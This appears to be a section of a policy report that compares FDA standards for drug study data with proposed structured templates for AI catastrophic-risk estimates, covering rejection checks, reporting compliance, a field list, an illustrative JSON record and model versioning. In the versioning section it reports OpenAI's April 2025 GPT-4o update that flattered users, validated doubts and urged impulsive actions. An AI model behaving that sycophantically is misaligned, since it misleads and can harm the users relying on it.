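The FDA gives automated analysis and data mining as reasons for wanting standardised data. Crandall (2022) explains in *FDA Study Data Technical Rejection Criteria (TRC)* that files with the right labels load directly into the agency's analysis software. The FDA also uses structured fields to review generic drugs. According to RAPS's *OGD director touts drop in refuse to receive determinations*, these fields help reviewers spot problems such as high-risk impurities and treat applications consistently, and the programme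 that uses them covers 95% of generic submissions.

An AI regulator could reanalyse test results in much the same way if it had the model's answer to every question, which the Every Eval Ever schema can store. An official could then regrade the answers, drop faulty questions, or check whether the model did well on one dangerous topic and badly on the rest. The five random samples per test that the EU code requires might show what a test is like, but nobody could recalculate a score from them.

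### When the dictionary changes

A new version of MedDRA comes out every March and September. The September 2019 version had no term for COVID-19, so a coder would probably have filed an early case under the broader term "Coronavirus infection". A year later, the dictionary had a term for the disease.

If two companies each ran a trial with eight such cases, and one coded its trial in the older version and the other in the newer, pooling the coded data would give two rows of eight instead of one row of sixteen. Existing terms can also move between groups, so a count can change even though no patient's record has changed.

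The usual remedy is to recode both trials in a single version of the dictionary, which is possible because the data still contain the doctor's original words. This works less well if the doctor wrote only "viral infection", since a later version cannot add details the doctor did not record.

A code list of AI harms would probably change at least as often. Each record should therefore include the code, the version of the list, and the developer's own description of the harm. If the regulator later split "cyberattack" into attacks on power grids and attacks on banks, somebody could reclassify the old estimates whose descriptions were specific enough. The developer would need to make new estimates for the others, because nobody can work out the probability of each kind of attack from the combined probability alone.

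### Refusal before anyone reads

The FDA announced in December 2014 that companies would have to submit study data in standard formats. The requirement applied to studies that began after 17 December 2016, or a year later for some applications. But the agency didn't reject submissions that broke the rules for almost five years.

*Update on Technical Rejection Criteria for Study Data* (Chen, 2019) reports that 32.0% of submissions with study data failed at least one of two basic checks between December 2016 and March 2018. In 2018 the figure was 21.6%. For 2020, *FDA Conformance Analysis and Upcoming Implementation of Technical Rejection Criteria* (Chen and Crandall, 2021) gives a failure rate of 29.7%, or 46.3% counting only submissions with data in the sections that the checks cover. The FDA had revised its criteria in between, so the rise after 2018 doesn't show that companies became more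 careless.

On 15 September 2021 the FDA's drug centre began to reject submissions that failed any of four automatic checks:

| Check | Why the FDA wants it |
|---|---|
| Each study has a trial summary file with its start date | The date determines which standards apply |
| Standard datasets have the correct labels | Software and reviewers can find them |
| The essential patient-level datasets and define.xml are present | Reviewers can load and understand the data |
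| An index links every file to its study | Otherwise reviewers see loose files and may miss some |

A submission that fails never enters the electronic document rooms where reviewers work.

Cong (2022) reports in *Technical Rejection Criteria for Study Data (TRC) and Beyond* that 28.1% of submissions with data in the relevant sections failed one of the first three checks in the last month before rejections began. The rate fell to 15.5% in the first month of rejections and to between 3.1% and 6.8% a month in the summer of 2022. Crandall, who included the index check, found that the failure rate fell from 39.9% to 6.6% by spring 2022.

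Quarterly figures in FDA's *Study Data Technical Rejection Criteria* (2023) help to separate the effect of refusal from that of other measures. They cover animal and laboratory studies in applications to test drugs on people:

| Quarter | What happened to faulty submissions | Studies with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Nothing | 61% |
| Spring 2021 | A warning, with a date set for rejections | 51% |
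| Summer 2021 | Warnings, then rejection from 15 September | 32% |
| Late 2021 | Rejection | 12% |
| Late 2022 | Rejection | 5% |

There is no control group, and the FDA was also helping companies to comply. But it had published a worksheet in January 2019 for checking submissions, and most of these studies still contained errors two years later. Errors fell steeply as the date for rejections approached and passed.

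Some of the fall could come from double counting, because a company that corrects a rejected submission may appear in the figures twice. If 51 of 100 studies failed and companies corrected and resubmitted all 51, the failure rate would fall from 51% to 34% (51 of 151), even though no first submission had been better prepared. The actual rate fell well below 34%.

The most common fault was a missing trial summary file, which affected 71% of the studies that failed the first check in the first year of rejections. For many older studies, a simplified file with one row would have been enough. The row holds the study's identifier, a code for the start date, the date itself, and, in a separate column, the reason for any missing date. A program can therefore tell a date that doesn't apply from one that somebody forgot, but it can't do so reliably from an "N/A" in the EU's Model Documentation Form.

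By 2023, few submissions failed the trial summary check. Crandall reports that the drug centre received 331,647 submissions that year, most of them without study data, and rejected roughly 1%. Only 65 failed the trial summary check, compared with 1,559 that would have failed it in 2020. The FDA had made the check slightly easier in March 2023 by moving the matching of study identifiers to a separate rule that does not lead to rejection. This change explains little of the drop, since only 123 submissions broke the separate rule in the rest of the year.

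All of this concerns form. A dangerous drug with tidy files passes every check, and reviewers then have to find the danger.

### Results that never arrive

The FDA also oversees a mandatory template that has no such gate. ClinicalTrials.gov is a public database run by the US National Library of Medicine. Sponsors (the companies, universities and others responsible for trials) must enter summary results of certain trials there within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. Zarin (2016) describes the fields as a "minimum reporting data set", with the basic information that readers need to understand a result.

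For *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the records of all registered trials every month from March 2018 to September 2019. They identified the trials whose results were legally due, excluding those with permission to report late. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported within the one-year limit. Including late reports, 2,686 (63.8%) had reported. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, which they blamed on a lack of enforcement.

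An older study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 13.4% of trials reported results within twelve months and 38.3% reported them at any time up to September 2013. Its sample probably included many trials that had no duty to report, so the improvement since then may be smaller than it looks.

The FDA (2026) most recently found that 29.6% of the studies that very probably have to report results had submitted none. This is lower than the earlier figure of 36.2%, but the two analyses selected their trials differently. Neither the FDA's figure nor the comparison shows how many studies reported on time. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

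Reminders can improve compliance with trial reporting rules. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, write that the FDA's formal notices have been very effective for the trials that receive them. But Craven (2021), in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*, reports that researchers who obtained the agency's records found it had not been notifying most sponsors in violation. Pressure from outsiders seems weaker. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that after a campaign group contacted 39 sponsors with poor records, their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months.

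Some sponsors may also be unsure whether the law applies to them. Califf and colleagues estimate that it covers fewer than 15% of the studies registered between 2017 and 2023, and cite interviews in which trial staff described confusion about the requirements. Resources also matter. In the study by DeVito and colleagues, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry as for universities and other sponsors outside the US government. Large companies typically have departments for this work, as Tidmarsh points out in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*.

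The contrast with the technical checks probably arises because a company that submits a drug application needs an answer, so a rejection delays it. After a disappointing trial, a company may need nothing further from the FDA, and leaving the results page blank doesn't delay its business. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with any report due after a model is already on sale.

The gaps also distort the database. The FDA complains that companies often leave out negative results, so readers see a disproportionate share of successes. Developers with the most worrying AI risk estimates would have the strongest reason to leave the field empty, so an average of the submitted figures would make the industry look safer than it is.

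### Fixing the plan before the results

Researchers write a clinical trial's protocol before they know the results. It sets out whom they will recruit, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Writing it afterwards would let them measure twenty outcomes and report whichever looked best. If the drug does nothing and the outcomes are independent, each with a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

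Clinical trial protocols have mostly been prose documents. ICH's M11 standard structures them through a guideline, a template, and a technical specification for exchanging their contents electronically. ICH adopted the final guideline, *Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025), on 19 November 2025, a little over three years after the first public draft. The European regulator, EMA, published its version of the specification that December (*ICH M11 Clinical electronic structured harmonised protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025)). M11 is now in its implementation phase, according to *Final ICH M11 CeSHarP Guideline*, so there is little experience yet of how well it works. If sponsors use it, software could compare the main outcome they planned with the one they reported.

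AI developers have the opposite temptation, since they usually hope to find no danger. If a model could help with a biological weapon, and five independent tests each had a 20% chance of missing this, the chance that at least one would miss it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that could choose its main test after seeing the results would therefore often have a reassuring one to choose.

The two versions of the virology test gave different pictures of o3, so the version a developer names in advance affects its conclusion, even if the developer chose it in good faith. A regulator could ask for a short protocol before testing starts, listing the exact tests, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the scores that would raise the risk estimate. Those scores would fill a gap that Reed and colleagues found in all three reports they examined. Developers would still need to be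 able to add tests when a model surprised them, but the record should show which tests they had planned.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drug regulators can standardise so much because the events they study occur in trials and can be counted. Some patients get headaches, for example, and a control group shows how many would have had one anyway. Specialists also broadly agree on what to measure for a given disease. Nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe of the size that California's law defines, so reports on that risk have no events to count.

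Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not help much either. If one model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe a year and another 0.01%, the chance of three years without one is 97% for the first and 99.97% for the second. After three such years, a regulator would have learned almost nothing about which model was a hundred times more dangerous.

Another difficulty is that AI models change faster than drugs. A company normally sells the same substance it tested, so a drug trial can run for years. An AI developer may replace a model or alter its filters within weeks, so a careful study could finish after the model it examined had gone out of use. Its results would apply to the successor only if somebody could show that the two models were alike in the ways that matter.

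Uplift studies resemble drug trials, and they could already use the same kind of records. If the records had one row per participant, a regulator could check, for instance, whether two unusually skilled people produced most of the difference between the groups with and without the model.

In Module 2, the drug company writes its conclusion about whether the benefits outweigh the risks in prose. The FDA doesn't ask for a single number for how dangerous the drug is, even though it has patient-level data, control groups and coded events. An AI template with a field for the probability of catastrophe would require more of developers than the FDA requires of drug companies, on the basis of much less evidence.

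## Which fields and definitions would an AI risk estimate need?

No current AI template has a field for the probability of a catastrophe, but most of the parts for a full risk record already exist in proposals for AI, vocabularies of AI risk and a nuclear engineering data format.

### Parts to borrow

Engineers who assess nuclear plants use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a rare accident. They break the accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI and provides a spreadsheet workbook. Assessors might split a misuse scenario into the probability that the model has a dangerous ability, the probability that someone misuses that ability if it exists, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm. With illustrative values of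 50%, 10% and 2%, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Each assessment starts with a sheet listing the date, the assessors and their organisation, the time frame, the model version, how much access the assessors had, and which safeguards they assumed. The assessors then give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues chose these broad levels to avoid false precision.

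The levels would need fixing before a regulator could use them. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries falls inside severity level 2, which runs from 20 deaths to 700, so an official who sees "level 2" can't tell whether the harm would be a catastrophe under the state's law. The likelihood scale has no level between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so an estimate of 1 in a billion has no code. The threshold for job losses falls from 12 million people at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5, presumably by mistake. The workbook was an early test version, and simple validation rules would catch both the gap and the mistake.

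The workbook also combines severity and likelihood into a single risk level from 0 to 9. Level 5 covers both a chance of at least 1 in 10 that 20 or more people die and a chance of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million that 3.5 million or more die. Readers can't recover the severity and likelihood from the combined level, just as they can't from the one-word scores that the EU code allows. A risk record should therefore keep the two separate, as the workbook's log does.

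A template could take its codes for harms from published vocabularies. *The AI risk repository* (2024) classifies risks by whose actions caused them, whether those actions were intentional, and when in the model's development or use the risks arise. A code for intent would show whether an estimate for "misbehaviour" includes innocent mistakes.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes two linked vocabularies. AIRO sets out how the parts of a risk relate, for example that a system has a risk and that a control reduces it. VAIR supplies 402 terms, including 44 sources of risk and 20 controls. AIRO separates a consequence, the direct outcome, from an impact, the effect on people, society or the environment. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a power station and hospital patients died, the shutdown would be the consequence and the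 deaths the impact. Two developers could both enter "attack on the power grid" when one had estimated the shutdown and the other the deaths.

Golpayegani and colleagues wrote these vocabularies for AI systems with a particular use, such as monitoring exams, and did not try to list every risk. A regulator would have to add terms for the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models. Researchers have reused AIRO, which provides the structure, more than VAIR, which lists the terms. Of the 63 studies that cited the AIRO paper, 22 reused the vocabulary, compared with 8 of the 58 that cited the VAIR paper. *AI Cards* (2024) bases its machine-readable documentation on AIRO, but cautions that the risk management standards behind AIRO differ fundamentally from the AI Act.

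Developers who already use different risk lists could keep them if somebody maintained a mapping between them. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, which stores several risk taxonomies in machine-readable files and maps between them. Organisations can add their own risks if they follow its schema. A mapping can link two names for a cyberattack, but it can't convert an estimate for attacks costing over $1 billion into one for attacks costing over $100 million.

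Sherman and Eisenberg have proposed "risk profiles", which would use a fixed set of categories to describe an AI system's risks before deployment. A profile would show an official which kinds of harm to examine, and a risk record could then give the probability of each.

The numerical estimate could follow a format for nuclear risk models. The Open-PSA Initiative's *Report Layer* describes how to store a calculated result, with optional entries for the mean, standard deviation and a range. Anyone who gives a range must also state its percentage, because a 90% range is wider than a 50% range for the same estimate.

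### A minimum record

Combining these parts with rules from the templates for models, accounts and drugs gives a minimum record with eleven mandatory fields. No single source proposes this list.

| Field | Definition | Permitted answers | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario and severity threshold | The event, and how bad it must be to count | A code, the version of the code list, a threshold and a short description | Readers compare the risk of any cyberattack with the risk of a billion-dollar one |
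| Unit of harm | What the threshold counts | Deaths; deaths or serious injuries; dollars of damage; other | Readers take 50 injuries for 50 deaths |
| Period | The time within which the event would happen | A start date and a number of months | A monthly risk looks smaller than an equal yearly one |
| Deployments covered | The uses of the model that the estimate includes | Public; vetted customers; internal; a combination | A figure for public use hides a riskier internal version |
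| Safeguards assumed | The protections that the estimate treats as working | All; none; a list | A well-protected model looks safer than it would be if its filters failed |
| Absolute or marginal risk | Whether the figure is a total or an increase | Absolute, with the events it includes; marginal, with the baseline | A small increase looks like a small total |
| Central estimate and uncertainty | The main figure, and how far off it could be | A probability and its type (mean, median, other); two bounds and their percentage | A cautious estimator's model looks more dangerous |
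| Method | How the estimator reached the figure | A code, then free text | An informal guess looks as solid as a detailed analysis |
| Evidence links | The tests and analyses behind the figure | References to other records | Nobody can tell which new result should change the estimate |
| Estimator | Who made the estimate | Names, organisation, link to the developer, access to the model | The developer's own figure looks independent |
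| Date | When the estimator finished | A date | Readers think the estimator ignored evidence that did not yet exist |

Each record would also need to identify the model version.

The fields for the period, safeguards, estimator and date come from the sheet of basic facts in Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook. The severity threshold and two of the units come from California's SB 53. Each harm code is stored with a description because drug trial datasets keep the doctor's words next to the dictionary term. The method field follows the EU's Model Documentation Form, and the evidence links follow the NIST draft, where one field can refer to another.

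The deployment field draws on Delaney and colleagues, whose definition of internal use covers both unreleased models and released models that a company runs internally with more abilities, wider access or weaker filters. A company's staff may therefore be using a more dangerous version of a model than its customers are.

### Choices that each developer must state

The record needs to state which unit and baseline the developer chose, but it doesn't need to establish which are best. Units of harm, for example, can relate casualties to financial damage at different rates. California treats 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of damage as parallel thresholds, which works out at $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. The thresholds in the three lowest severity levels of Wisakanto and colleagues work out at $10 million per death.

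An attack that kills 15 people and causes $800 million of damage crosses neither of California's thresholds. If a template required developers to convert deaths into money, the total would be $1.1 billion at $20 million per death but $950 million at $10 million per death, so the choice of rate would determine whether the attack counted as a billion-dollar catastrophe. A separate field for the unit lets developers report deaths as deaths, and a regulator who wants a combined figure can choose the rate.

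The baseline can change a figure even more. Suppose the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, from any cause, is 5% in a world without AI, 6% with the models already on the market, and 6.2% once a new model is released. The developer of the new model could truthfully report any of these:

- 6.2%, the total chance of such an attack
- 1.2 percentage points, the increase over a world without AI
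- 0.2 percentage points, the increase over existing models

"Absolute" is ambiguous too. It could mean the chance of any such attack, or only of attacks to which this model contributes materially, which is closer to how SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. Wisakanto and colleagues want absolute estimates, while Ziosi and colleagues describe a risk-modelling method that starts from a baseline without AI. These are all reasonable things to estimate, so the code list should include an option for each.

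Developers must also state what kind of central estimate they are giving. Under Wisakanto and colleagues' method, team members estimate the risk separately, discuss large differences, and then report the highest well-justified figure to avoid underestimating it. If three assessors end up at 0.1%, 0.2% and a well-justified 1%, the team reports 1%. A developer that used the median would report 0.2% from the same estimates, so its risk would appear five times lower.

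A similar problem arises when one harm could come about in several ways. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier AI risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios, none of them dominant. Wisakanto and colleagues' report card uses the highest risk level of any scenario as its summary figure. If ten independent scenarios each have a 0.1% chance, the highest is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one happens is about 1%. The description of the harm therefore has to state whether the estimate covers one scenario or all of them.

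### Why a field is blank

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed 450,000 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated risk text from a set of 2,672 cards. As with any unexplained blank, readers can't tell why the other 86% don't mention risks. These cards come from all kinds of developers, so the figures don't describe frontier companies in particular.

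A risk record could avoid this by rejecting any empty field that lacks a reason code. The FDA's trial summary file does something similar with its separate column for the reason a date is missing. Three codes would cover most cases:

| Code | Meaning | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | Nobody has tried to make the estimate | Why not, and when it will happen |
| No estimate possible | Somebody tried, but could not defend even a wide range | The methods they tried, what evidence is missing, and a judgement in words |
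| Withheld for security | The answer exists, but publishing it could help an attacker | Who has seen the full answer |

The codes call for different responses. A regulator could set a deadline for an assessment that nobody has made, pay for research where no estimate is possible, and ask to see an answer that the developer has withheld.

For some risks, the honest answer would be "no estimate possible." Ziosi and colleagues write that harms such as discrimination are hard to express as clear estimates, and that a lack of relevant historical data hinders estimates for loss of control over AI. Requiring developers to give a number in such cases would fill the database with guesses that readers could mistake for findings.

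The code would also be the easiest to abuse, since a developer could use it in place of any awkward estimate. The requirement to list the methods they tried would make that harder, as would a rule that a very wide range counts as an answer. A range from one in a million to 5% shows at least that the developer can't rule out a serious risk. If a developer used the code for a harm that three competitors had given ranges for, an official could ask why it couldn't do the same.

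The code "withheld for security" should apply to individual fields. A developer might publish the probability of a biological attack but withhold the test results that show which steps the model does well. The public record could show the code in the withheld fields, and the regulator's version could contain the full answers, much like the confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues recommend.

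A developer that has no estimate of a probability must leave the field blank rather than enter 0. Otherwise, a program that averages the figures will include the 0 as if the model posed no risk.

### Two estimates with different periods

Suppose developer A reports a 0.2% chance that its model contributes materially to a cyberattack causing over $1 billion of damage within six months. Its record might look like this:

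```json
{
  "model_version": "A-2.1",
  "harm": {
    "code": "CY-3",
    "list_version": "2026-1",
    "threshold": 1000000000,
    "description": "One cyberattack, by any route"
  },
  "unit": "usd_damage",
  "period": {"start": "2026-12-01", "months": 6},
  "deployments": ["public", "internal"],
  "safeguards": "all_active",
  "risk_type": "absolute_material_contribution",
  "estimate": {
    "central": 0.002, "type": "mean",
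    "lower": 0.0005, "upper": 0.008, "range_percent": 90
  },
  "method": {"code": "expert_panel", "details": "Six experts"},
  "evidence": [
    "test-0412",
    {"value": null, "reason": "withheld_for_security",
     "seen_by": "regulator"}
  ],
  "estimator": {
    "names": ["J. Example"], "organisation": "Developer A",
    "link": "developer", "access": "full"
  },
  "date": "2026-11-20"
}
```

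Developer B reports a 1% chance of the same harm within 36 months. Its deployments, safeguards and type of risk also match A's. Judged by the percentages alone, B's model looks five times as dangerous as A's.

Three years contain six half-years. If the chance of an attack is the same in each and doesn't depend on what happened before, A's risk over three years is:

1 − 0.998⁶ ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%

A's model is therefore slightly riskier. Converting B's estimate instead gives the same ranking, since 1% over three years is about 0.17% per half-year, compared with A's 0.2%. But the ranking is only a best guess, because A's range becomes roughly 0.3% to 4.7% over three years, and B's 1% lies well inside it.

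Engineers often assume a constant rate too. The Open-PSA Initiative's *Anatomy of the Model Exchange Format* illustrates a failure probability with the formula 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and t is the time. A constant rate may be reasonable for a pump that wears out slowly. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that the failure rate for AI should vary over time, because developers keep changing their models and a model may fail in ways that nobody foresaw.

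A changing rate could reverse the ranking. If A kept fixing weaknesses and the risk halved every six months, A's total over three years would be about 0.4%, well below B's. If attackers kept finding better ways around the safeguards and the risk doubled every six months, A's total would be about 12%.

The half-years may also not be independent. Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance that its model can give attackers decisive help and, if it can, a 20% chance of an attack in each half-year. The risk for the first half-year is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%, exactly as A reported. But a model that can't help attackers in the first half-year can't help them in the sixth either, if nothing about it changes. The risk over three years is then:

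0.01 × (1 − 0.8⁶) ≈ 0.0074, or 0.74%

B's model is now riskier, although neither developer has changed its reported figure. A regulator can't tell from 0.2% alone which calculation is right, but A can, because it knows what the figure consists of. Developers should therefore do the conversion themselves. In Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook, assessors who use a different time frame convert their estimate to the standard one and document the change. A regulator could likewise ask for every estimate over one standard period and let developers add estimates for other periods.

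If the rate is constant again but A's record has `"none_active"` instead of `"all_active"`, A's 1.2% is the risk once someone has got round all its safeguards, while B's 1% still assumes that B's safeguards work. If A's safeguards would prevent more than about a sixth of the attacks, its model would be the safer of the two in normal use. B's model could also be much more dangerous than A's if B's safeguards failed. The records don't show how much either company's safeguards reduce the risk, so readers again can't rank the models, even after converting the estimates to the same period. To make the estimates comparable, each developer would have to submit a second one using the other's assumption about safeguards.

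### Sending the model along with the number

In the nuclear industry, analysts can share the whole calculation behind a risk figure. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial problem, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards through what happens if each protective measure succeeds or fails. The Open-PSA Model Exchange Format stores both kinds of tree, with their probabilities, in a file that different programs can read. Rauzy's *Towards an International Standard for PSA Models* lists cross-checking calculations and reviewing existing models among its reasons for a standard.

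The format's documentation includes a simple fault tree in which a motor fails to start if the primary motor fails or no current reaches it. Suppose these two failures are independent and have made-up probabilities of 1% and 2%. The chance that the motor fails to start is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. A reviewer who thinks power cuts are more common can change the 2% to 5% and get about 6%. The analyst can also label any part of the tree, and the motor example has a label with a warning that the tree leaves out failures of the secondary motor.

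An AI regulator could check a misuse estimate in the same way. In the earlier example, the developer multiplied 50%, 10% and 2% to get 0.1%. If the regulator had evidence that misuse was 30% likely, it could replace the 10% and get 0.3%. If it had only the final figure, it could not tell which step it disagreed with.

The format also lets analysts mark events that are not independent as "common cause groups". Suppose an AI model has two safeguards, a filter on its answers and a system that monitors its users, and each misses 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% of attacks if they fail independently, but 10% if the same attacks get past both. A developer that submitted a tree would have to show which assumption it made.

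Researchers have begun to build models of this kind for AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe one approach that splits representative scenarios into sequences of events, sets a baseline without AI for each, and uses test scores to estimate how much AI changes each step. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. The method would give a developer a probability and a file of the steps behind it.

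Open-PSA's history suggests that sharing such files is feasible but slow to spread. In *Validation of the Open PSA Model Exchange Format*, Epstein, Reinhart and Rauzy describe a test using the risk model of Germany's Brunsbüttel nuclear plant. Software exported the model from RiskSpectrum, a widely used commercial program, into the open format and imported it back. They judged that they were about 85% of the way to having different programs interpret a model the same way, and they expected the rest to be harder. Epstein and Rauzy were promoting the format, so the assessment was not independent.

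The initiative began in 2007, but most nuclear risk tools still use proprietary formats, according to *A Study on Model Exchange Between RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE PSA codes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Thabethe and Nevhorwa. They are working on a converter between two of the main programs. Publishing an open format evidently isn't enough to get it widely adopted, so an AI regulator that wanted one would probably have to require it before developers settled on incompatible tools.

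The Open-PSA Initiative considers it almost impossible, and probably undesirable, to fix the format of result reports completely, because tools differ and new methods keep appearing. It offers a checklist that could guide the free text in the method field of an AI risk record. The list includes the software version, the mathematical definition of the result, any approximations, and any cutoff below which the calculation ignores unlikely events. The cutoff matters because ignored events can add up. If an analyst drops a thousand separate scenarios that each have a one-in-a-million chance, the analysis omits a total risk of about 0.1%.

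AI models are harder to represent as trees than power stations are. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network in this way. An AI model might also cause harm by a route that no tree contains, so a submitted tree would show only the routes the developer had considered.

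That would still help a regulator compare figures from two developers. If only the developer with the higher figure had included the theft of its model, the difference might come from that branch and not from the other developer's product being safer. The regulator would have to keep many of these files secret, since a detailed tree of how someone could build a weapon with a model's help would also help an attacker.

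## How should reports keep track of model versions and revised estimates?

A risk record has to identify the model it describes by more than a product name, because developers keep changing their models after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in ChatGPT, each with new training. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a noticeably more sycophantic version, which flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The next day it began to restore the previous version.

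In less than a week, OpenAI used the name "GPT-4o" for the earlier model, a retrained version, the retrained version with new instructions, and then the earlier model again. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update. An outsider who published a risk estimate for "GPT-4o" on 26 April could have been describing a model that users no longer had.

### What counts as the same model

The European Commission's guidelines, which METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes, treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. By that test, the two versions of GPT-4o were probably one model. Amironesei and Dunietz distinguish versions only by their architecture and parameters, so retraining produces a new version but changing the system prompt doesn't.

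Both definitions are too broad for a risk estimate. Further training changes the model's weights and abilities, while a new system prompt can change how readily it helps. A model that gains a tool for running code can carry out an attack it could previously only describe. A weaker filter blocks fewer dangerous answers, and more computation lets the model reason for longer about a hard problem. Samwald and colleagues find some of these factors in the EU code, under which risk assessments should consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs.

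Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows how much can change around fixed weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in spring 2026, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that none of them affected the weights. For someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 with the default settings, the tool went through these states:

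| Dates | Reasoning effort | Model's earlier reasoning | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium (previously high) | Kept | No strict length limits |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Lost in some sessions, through a bug | No strict length limits |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Lost in some sessions | No strict length limits |
| 10 to 15 April | High | Kept | No strict length limits |
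| 16 to 19 April | High | Kept | Strict length limits |

The length limits cut the model's score on one evaluation by 3%, although Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no decline. These changes made the product worse rather than more dangerous. But switching from medium to high effort, which makes a model better at programming, could also make it better at hacking, and the model's name would stay the same.

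The identifiers that a template could use all miss some changes:

| Identifier | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Product name, such as "GPT-4o" | A product | Retraining and every other change |
| Dated snapshot, such as "GPT-4 0314" | One released set of weights, if the developer labels it honestly | Prompts, tools, filters and effort settings |
| Cryptographic hash of the weights | The exact files | Everything outside the files |
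| Service endpoint | The address where customers reach the model | Any change behind the address |

A hash can also change when nothing important about the model has changed, such as when the same weights are saved in another file format.

A better identifier would cover the whole configuration. The developer could list the hash of the weights and the versions of the prompt, tools, safeguards and effort settings in a file, then use the hash of that file as the identifier. Changing any item would change the identifier. The developer could publish the identifier and share the list only with the regulator.

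Developers could not produce a new risk estimate for every new identifier, so each estimate should cover a stated range of configurations. For example, Claude Code users could choose a higher effort level than the medium default, so an estimate based on the default would have missed some of the risk. A developer that estimates risk at the highest available setting can change the default without a new estimate, but would need one before adding a higher setting.

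Somebody still has to decide which changes fall outside the range. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports a study of 143 changelogs from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025. The study classed 61.1% of the updates as potentially raising systemic risk and 4.8% as focused on safety. The first group includes even updates that only made a model more widely available. The article proposes a full assessment for updates that expand a model's abilities, add features or bring it to new platforms, and a simpler assessment or none for minor improvements. Such a rule would depend on developers recognising which updates are minor, and OpenAI wrongly expected its April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle".

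### Four version numbers

A changed risk figure can come from a change in the model, but also from a revised report, a new estimation method or a redesigned template. Each needs its own version number:

| Version of | Changes when | Error if the number is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The configuration changes | Readers apply an estimate to a model that nobody assessed |
| The report | The developer revises the document, even for an unchanged model | Readers quote a figure that the developer has withdrawn |
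| The estimation method | The tests, assumptions or calculations change | Readers mistake a change in measurement for a change in risk |
| The template | Its publisher adds, removes or redefines a field | Readers think a developer skipped a question that nobody had asked |

The EU's documentation form and the NIST draft have fields for the first two, but neither gives the estimation method a number.

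The template needs a version number because its contents can change. The November 2025 version of METR's example framework, which developers can copy, has a section on risk reports for internal use, but the August version has no such heading. If a company's document lacks that section, readers can't tell whether the company left something out unless they know which version it followed.

### When the EU code requires an update

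Under Measure 7.6 of the EU code, signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risk has become materially weaker. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the company said its justification would fail has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or opportunities to act have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing effort.
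- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, such as much better test methods.

The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, and must give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If the company itself changes a model, it must complete a full risk assessment and the update before putting the changed version on the market.

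These triggers depend on what the company notices. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, before the code existed, its offline tests generally looked good, and none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. A developer in that position could honestly conclude that its justification still held.

The code therefore also requires a company to send the AI Office a new version of the report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The company can skip this update if the model's abilities, tendencies and opportunities to act haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

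The first exception depends only on whether the model has changed, so no routine update is required if attackers find better ways to use an unchanged model. The AI Office then has to rely on the company to recognise one of the other grounds for an update. Routine updates also stop for an older model once the company's newer models have overtaken it, even if it is still on sale.

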